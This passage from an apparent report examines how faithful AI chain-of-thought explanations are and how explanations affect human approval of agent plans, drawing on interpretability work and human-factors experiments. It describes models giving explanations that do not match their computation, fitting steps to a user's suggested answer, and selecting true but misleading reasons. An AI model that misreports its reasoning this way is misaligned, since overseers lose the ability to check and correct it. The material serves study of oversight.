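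A\* keeps a list of cells to explore. It always takes the cell with the lowest value of

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g*(*n*) is the distance travelled from the start to cell *n*, and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The record, or trace, has an entry for every cell that A\* adds to the list and every cell that it finishes with. A trained model writes a trace of its own and then a path. A checker replays the trace and rejects it at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall or exploring a cell that isn't on the list. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different path from the one the model gave.

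The researchers also trained a model on swapped traces, in which every maze came with the trace of some other maze.

| Training data | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes and paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Mazes, their own traces and paths | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Mazes, swapped traces and paths | 83.3% | 0% |

The middle row alone is weak evidence of a disconnect, because a single error among hundreds of entries makes a trace invalid, and nearly all the traces passed. The link weakened on harder problems. In a separate test with mazes that needed longer traces than any in training, the model solved 16%, and only about half of those solutions had valid traces.

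The swapped traces are the stronger evidence that intermediate text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. They describe a different maze, so a reader could learn nothing from them about why a path turns left. Yet the model that wrote them found eight times as many correct paths as the model that wrote no trace. On a second type of maze, with loops and open areas, the model with swapped traces solved 89%, compared with 56% for the model with normal traces.

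Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths, did not reliably improve the validity of the traces. For the normal model on the second type of maze, the share of correct paths rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of those with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. On the first type, validity rose slightly. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) finds this unsurprising, because such training usually ignores the content of the intermediate text.

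These models had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results for an 8-billion-parameter language model they trained further on the same data. All of these models are far smaller than those behind current agents. The experiment tests validity more directly than faithfulness, since it doesn't show what the networks computed while they produced the traces.

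### Evidence from inside the network

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of parts of the model from units called features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept, and traced which features influenced which others. Then they suppressed or boosted features in the original model to check whether its output changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

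When the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92, while another determined from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model's explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method does give 95, so the explanation is valid, but it is unfaithful because the model did not use that method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

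In another case, the model had to multiply a cosine it could not compute by 5. The user suggested that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its steps to fit.

The model also selected some words well before it wrote them. After a first line of verse ending in "grab it", it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line built around "habit". When they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, the next line ended in the injected word 70% of the time.

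These are selected examples from one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned words in about half of the poems.

Two studies in 2026 tested the rhyming result on open models. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed the activations at the end of the first line to favour a different rhyme, which changed both the last word of the second line and the words leading up to it. In one example, the second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that this kind of planning is universal among language models.

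Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more cautious. They distinguish forward planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words leading up to that word. The largest model they analysed in this way, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3, did both over a very short distance, writing "an" because it was about to write "accountant". In couplets it planned the rhyme, but the words leading up to a new rhyme made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original words had.

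The disagreement is partly about what counts as planning backwards. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, and found that the remaining words still led models to the intended rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen applied a stricter test by asking whether the altered words suited the new rhyme better than the old words did.

A model can settle on its ending first and then write words that appear to lead there. This applies to agents too, although planning a delivery round is very different from choosing a rhyme a line ahead. When an agent states a reason before a decision, the order does not show that the decision came from that reason.

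### Whether an unfaithful reason is any use

A sceptic might argue that unfaithful reasons are worthless to someone who has to approve an agent's plan:

1. The person reads the agent's reasons in order to decide whether to approve the plan.
2. Reasons help with that decision only if they reveal what produced the plan.
3. Unfaithful reasons do not reveal what produced the plan.
4. Therefore unfaithful reasons do not help the person decide.

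Barez and colleagues hold that a chain of thought is insufficient as an explanation without further checks, but they would keep it for communication and monitoring. They worry that people skip the checks. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought, and about 22% relied on the text as an account of the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

The weak point of the argument is its second premise, because a person can judge reasons by checking their claims, whatever their origin. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a diagnosis by copying similar cases and then justifies it from a textbook. The justification is unfaithful, but a doctor can still use it to verify the diagnosis. Similarly, the robot's comparison of 13 minutes with 18 is just as useful if another program computed it after the choice, since the nurse can look up the failure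 rates and do the calculation.

This reply works as long as the claims are checkable and together settle the question, but it fails when the agent selects which claims to give. Suppose a request mentions that the head nurse prefers the passage, and the agent answers that the passage is more reliable. If the request had named the corridor instead, the agent might have answered that the corridor is four minutes quicker and needs no badge. All of these claims are true, so a nurse who checked them would approve either route without knowing that the remark about the head nurse had determined the choice. The comparison of expected costs avoids this problem because it covers both routes and both objectives.

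Checking also fails for claims that nobody can verify in time, such as "this route is unlikely to disturb anyone".

Verified claims are also a poor guide to what the agent will do in other cases. If it chose the passage because of failures in the corridor, it should switch at night, when the corridor is emptier, but if it chose the passage because of the head nurse, it won't. In that case, correcting the failure rates won't change its choice either. Barez and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, classifies the cyclist as a static sign and reports "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe the report will look for a fault in detection, when the fault is in classification.

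A developer can test the stated reason directly by giving the agent the same request with the corridor's failure rate changed from 20% to 2%. The corridor is then the better route, so an agent that was weighing failures should take it. The developer can also delete the remark about the head nurse and see whether the route changes. Neither test needs access to the network, but each covers only one suspected cause. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which runs experiments of this kind on language models, found reasoning that left out important parts of the decision, and a developer may not think to test those.

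Another option is to take the choice away from the language model. Young describes Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into a program and the program computes the answer. In the hospital, a language model could enter the travel times and failure rates into the planning model and let the planner choose the route. The expected costs would then determine the route. The nurse would still have to check the entries, because a language model swayed by the head nurse could enter a failure rate that favours the passage.

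## What the layers do for the people who decide

A nurse who has to approve the robot's route can use any reason that helps her tell a good plan from a bad one, wherever the reason comes from. Researchers have tested whether such information helps people who supervise vehicles, robots and software agents. In many of these experiments, one group sees only the plan while other groups also see reasons, predictions or uncertainty, roughly following the SAT levels.

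### What counts as success

A successful explanation makes people accept good plans and reject bad ones. Suppose the hospital robot proposes 100 routes, of which 80 are good, and the nurse can approve or refuse each one.

| What the nurse gets | Good routes accepted | Bad routes rejected | Correct decisions | Routes accepted in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 78 | 82 |
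| A persuasive explanation | 78 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 80 | 96 |
| An informative explanation | 74 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 90 | 78 |

With the persuasive explanation, she trusts the robot more and is right slightly more often, but she now misses nearly every bad route. She accepts fewer routes with the informative explanation than with none. Researchers who measured only trust would wrongly conclude that the persuasive explanation is better.

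This can happen with real explanations. Felder and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Accepting bad recommendations is called over-reliance, and human-factors researchers call it complacency when it comes from a failure to check.

### Choosing between two plans

Some of the best evidence that explanations help comes from IMPACT, a US military project in which one operator directs several unmanned vehicles. Participants received a mission, such as searching an area, and an agent offered two plans and recommended one. They had to weigh the vehicles' speed, sensor coverage and capabilities against the commander's priorities. They also received four intelligence messages, only two of which were relevant.

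Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, gives the results of the first experiment, by Mercado and colleagues:

| What the agent showed | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The plans only | 76% | 55% |
| The plans and the agent's reasons | 87% | 67% |
| The plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

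The reasons improved decisions about both good and bad recommendations. Statements of uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", made little difference when the recommendation was good but helped people reject bad ones. That makes sense, because the statements show people where to look for flaws in a plan. Participants took no longer to decide and did not report a heavier workload. They also trusted the agent's recommendations more when they saw its reasons and uncertainty than when they saw only the plans.

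A second experiment, by Stowers and colleagues, separated the agent's predictions from its uncertainty. All 53 student participants saw the agent's reasons. The researchers then added its predictions, such as which vehicle would arrive first, and finally its uncertainty, along with any assumptions it had made as a result. In one mission, the length of a search was uncertain, so the agent assumed that the vehicles would find the missing man quickly.

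The agent's recommendation was right in five of eight cases, so someone who always accepted it would have been right 62.5% of the time. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that correct choices rose when the display included predictions, and again when it included uncertainty. Participants took a few seconds longer to respond, but their measured workload did not rise. According to Bhaskara, the display with uncertainty got the lowest ratings for ease of use, although the early report of the experiment did not show whether the difference was significant.

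In the Mercado experiment, the agent's recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the information supporting them was always accurate, so participants could rely on the explanation to judge the plan. A nurse working with the hospital robot has no guarantee that the information in its explanations is accurate.

### How one more fact can bring complacency back

In other experiments, additional information made decisions worse. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), 60 people supervised a convoy of three vehicles with help from RoboLeader. In each of three missions, RoboLeader recommended six route changes, two of them wrong. To recognize the wrong ones, participants had to notice messages from their commander that contradicted or updated the map. They were also watching camera feeds for threats and answering the commander's questions, and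 a new message arrived about every 30 seconds.

| What RoboLeader's message contained | Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | Correct choices, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation only | 3.25 | 14.1 |
| The recommendation and a reason | 1.14 | 15.7 |
| The recommendation, a reason and the age of the report | 2.65 | 14.7 |

Participants who were given no reason accepted just over half of the wrong recommendations. Giving a reason of a few words, such as "dense fog", cut this to about a fifth, but adding the age of the report raised it to 44%. Both changes were statistically significant, but the differences in total correct choices were not, because most recommendations were right and participants in every group accepted nearly all of those. A study that reported only the total could easily have missed the effect.

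The people who made the best decisions were those who were given a reason but not its age. Bhaskara notes that they also gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings for usability and trust, though the trust ratings differed only slightly between the groups. Having to think about whether to obey the agent may have made it less pleasant to use.

Wright chose the age of the report as an example of information that a designer might include but a user might not know how to apply. This may explain why including the age hurt, while IMPACT's uncertainty messages helped. "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" connects the doubt to something the operator is already comparing, but "1 hour" does not. If the hospital robot reports that a trolley blocked the corridor 40 minutes ago, it should probably add that trolleys there usually move within ten minutes. Wright did not test messages that interpreted the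 age in this way.

In a second experiment, participants also received information about the alternative route. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) report in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on complacency. Including the age of the report still seemed to encourage complacency, as people decided faster and did worse. Participants rejected more recommendations than in the first experiment, whatever RoboLeader's messages contained. Since they could now compare the routes themselves, they learned less from its reasons.

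### What the reviews add up to

Bhaskara reviewed five studies, including the two IMPACT experiments and Wright's first, and found that reasons usually improved performance but further information had mixed effects. In a study of the Autonomous Squad Member, people best understood the robot's reasoning and likely future when the display included predictions. When the researchers added information about uncertainty, this advantage was no longer significant. In another study, participants who saw predictions while planning a route for a team of soldiers and a robot used more of the robot's fuel than those who saw only reasons.

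The findings on workload were more consistent. None of the three studies that measured it found an increase with a fuller explanation, and only one of three found that people responded more slowly.

The studies are hard to combine because they used "high transparency" to mean different things. In one it referred to uncertainty, in another to predictions, and in Wright's to the age of a report. Averaging their results would mix the effects of these different kinds of information.

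This problem also affects formal meta-analyses, which pool the measured effects of many experiments. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect, because an average can be inconclusive when there is too little data or when interventions help in some studies and harm in others.

Some later results are more favourable. In an experiment described in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), people with a more transparent display used the advice more accurately, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the system more. Feedback meant to bring their trust into line with the system's reliability did not improve how accurately they used the advice.

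Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, studied a system that steers ships away from collisions. It found that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, tested 34 professional navigators, so evidence that transparency matters does not come only from students.

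Giving people a relevant reason often seems to help them use advice well. Each display has to be tested to find out whether it should also show predictions and uncertainty, because the effect depends heavily on the details of the message.

### A robot that says how confident it is

A robot can also help people decide by stating its chance of doing well, without giving reasons. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid. Falling into a crater ended the task in failure, and driving over debris could push the robot off course. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and places it had already been. At any time, a participant could drive the robot, let it drive itself or abort the mission.

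The bonus payments gave people a reason to choose carefully. Each task started with five points. A failure cost all five, an abort cost three, and each move by hand cost 0.1. If the robot drove itself the whole way and failed with probability *p*, the expected loss was 5*p* points, so aborting was the better choice when

5*p* > 3, or *p* > 60%

Driving by hand was safer if the participant was careful, but 30 moves carried the same penalty as an abort. Participants who had a forecast of failure therefore had a reason to use it.

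Before some tasks, the robot described its confidence in one of five phrases, from "very bad" to "very good". There were three conditions:

- Informed: the robot simulated the task 100 times and chose the phrase from its outcome assessment, the score that compares likely results with a minimum standard.
- Random: the robot picked one of the five phrases at random.
- Absent: the robot said nothing. Every participant did some tasks this way.

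Missions failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none, though the effect was modest. Participants also aborted more missions, perhaps because they learned from an unfavorable report that the task was hard. Given the payoffs, aborting was better than failing, though it didn't count as a success.

Informed reports hardly changed people's trust in the robot. Ratings of its reliability and capability were slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. How well the robot drove had a large effect on both ratings. This is close to ideal, because people made better use of the robot without thinking much more highly of it.

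The random reports show whether people can tell a worthless forecast from a useful one. The researchers measured how much of the driving people left to the robot with

control = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

This measure is 1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the person does. If the robot makes 20 moves and the person makes 10, it is (20 − 10)/30, or about 0.33.

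Across all the reports, people let the robot do more of the driving when the phrase was "fair" or better than when it was "bad" or "very bad". They tended to follow the phrase whether or not it was accurate. On a map where the accurate report would be "very bad", a random report is "good" or "very good" 40% of the time, and many people would then hand over control when the robot was most likely to do badly.

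The random condition could also have tested whether any benefit of informed reports comes from their content or from people becoming more attentive after any message about danger. If attention were the whole explanation, random reports would reduce failures too. But the researchers left the random reports out of their statistical tests of failures and trust, so the published analysis does not separate these two explanations.

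The informed reports were probably too optimistic for half of the design, in which the robot was set to drive badly, making about half of its moves at random. The paper describes the simulations behind the reports as using the good driving policy. The benefit might have been larger if the forecast had accounted for the bad driving.

The hospital nurse will probably act on whatever chance of success the robot gives, so someone has to check those figures before she sees them.

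### Editing the plan of an everyday assistant

Language-model agents write plans that are easy to read, which could make the plans easier to correct. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned the steps into actions in a simulation. The study varied whether people could take part in the planning and in the execution.

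People who took part could repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution, and the agent then did the tasks better. But taking part did not make them better at trusting the outcome when it was right and doubting it when it was wrong. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled participants into trusting the agent when it was wrong.

Readers can check the steps in a plan much more easily than they can notice a missing condition. For example, a plan to book a return flight might be to search for flights, compare prices, select the cheapest and pay. Every step is sensible and in the right order, so the plan is easy to approve. But if it leaves out the condition that the flight home has to leave after the Friday meeting, the agent may book the wrong flight.

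Involvement also placed a high cognitive load on people and made them less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, they made a good plan worse. He and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the amount of involvement to the task and the user instead of asking everyone to review everything.

Because an editable plan also gives people more control, the study tested involvement rather than explanation. It is still relevant to explanation because it shows that people can improve some results without learning when to trust the agent. Someone who corrects a flight date fixes that booking but may be no better at judging whether the next plan is wrong.

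### Approving plans at work

Coding agents have made plan approval a daily task for many programmers, and two studies from November 2026 suggest that people often do it quickly. Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited their time on them or passed straight through the review. One had been asked to confirm so many things that the response had become "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another estimated that reading a skipped section of a plan would have saved 30 minutes.

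Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a tool that makes plans easier to question. It lists the agent's assumptions with the evidence for each, the alternatives the agent rejected and the sources the agent could not reach. It also shows how the agent will check each part of the work. Programmers can comment on any of these items. Sixteen developers each planned one feature of a bookmark manager with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex.

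| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests, checks or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Participants' accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

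With Waypoint, developers asked for more of the things a review is supposed to produce, and the agents mostly did as asked. These are real benefits, but the review took more than twice as long.

The developers felt more ready to approve plans, but that is not evidence that they understood them better. Although 15 of the 16 said that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, a quiz on the code and the accepted plan showed no significant difference between the two tools. The quiz had only three questions, so it could have missed a real improvement.

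The study also cannot show whether Waypoint helps people reject bad plans, because there may have been no seriously bad plans to reject. Agents carried out all 32 accepted plans, and every result passed the researchers' tests, as did 16 attempts made without a plan. However, the tests were incomplete, since one agent passed despite skipping the planned web and mobile changes. An experiment on rejection would need to include some plans with known faults, as the experiments with IMPACT and RoboLeader did.

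Programmers also approve individual actions while an agent works, such as running a command or reading a file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Yet running a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code.

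Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than developers who knew of none. One possible reason is that heavy users both see more incidents and grow tired of prompts, but the survey cannot test this. It also relies on self-reports, and its respondents were not a representative sample of developers.

Most respondents said that agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. Respondents said that reliability would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses also included a request for limits on what an agent can do, a view of what it is doing or a way to undo it. Being able to undo an agent's actions makes careless approval less harmful, and may help more than a better explanation that people do not read.

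### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is how much else people have to do. The IMPACT participants had a few messages to read, but their main task was choosing between the plans. Wright's participants were also guarding a convoy. Once they acknowledged a recommendation, the simulation paused until they chose. They could take as long as they liked, but they took about eight seconds on average, whatever the message contained. By the time the simulation paused, they may already have missed the commander's message that showed the recommendation was wrong. Similarly, giving a nurse with six patients longer to press a button will not help if she has not seen the notice about the builders.

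Experience probably matters too. A navigator knows how ships behave and may see that a predicted course is unrealistic, while an online volunteer learned about craters and debris ten minutes earlier. Wright measured personal differences such as spatial ability, working memory and attitudes to automation, and found that such differences affected the results when participants had information about both routes. But none of these experiments gave beginners and experts the same explanations for the same task, so they cannot show how much experience changes the effect.

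The agent's reliability changes what a human review is worth. With reasons and uncertainty on the display, participants in the Mercado experiment accepted 89% of good recommendations and rejected 81% of bad ones. If an agent is right with probability *r*, people with those rates decide correctly in

0.89*r* + 0.81(1 − *r*)

of cases. Someone who accepts everything is right in *r* of cases.

| Agent's recommendations that are right | Correct decisions with review | Correct decisions if the person accepts everything |
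|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 86% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 87% | 80% |
| 95% | 89% | 95% |

Human review stops increasing the number of correct decisions once the agent is right about 88% of the time. Above that accuracy, people reject more good plans than bad ones. An explanation that appears to succeed with a poor agent could therefore appear to fail with a better one.

Counting decisions treats all mistakes as equal, but they rarely are. At 95% reliability, people reviewing 100 recommendations reject about 10.5 of the 95 good ones and catch about four of the five bad ones. The review is still worthwhile if accepting a bad plan does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Wrongly rejecting a route delays the nurse by a few minutes, while a failed delivery can make a patient miss a dose, so she should often keep reviewing a very reliable robot's routes. These figures leave out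 the time she spends reviewing, which also matters.

People's behaviour would change as well. According to Wright and colleagues, consistently reliable systems encourage overtrust, as do inexperience and high workload. A nurse who has approved 60 good routes in a row has had little practice at spotting a bad one. The 81% comes from an experiment with many bad recommendations and would probably fall if they were rare.

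Finally, people need something to check the plan against. In the trade-off experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, people were better at judging plans when they could see the alternatives. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed's participants had only a dark map and a phrase, so before they set off they could not tell a genuine "good" from a random one. People also can't check a plausible plan from an assistant if nothing shows which condition it has left out.

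A designer can often add the missing comparison. The hospital robot could show the figures for the corridor beside those for the passage and let the nurse open the log of recent trips. If the last three trips through the passage all failed, she can refuse that route even though the robot still estimates a 95% chance of success.
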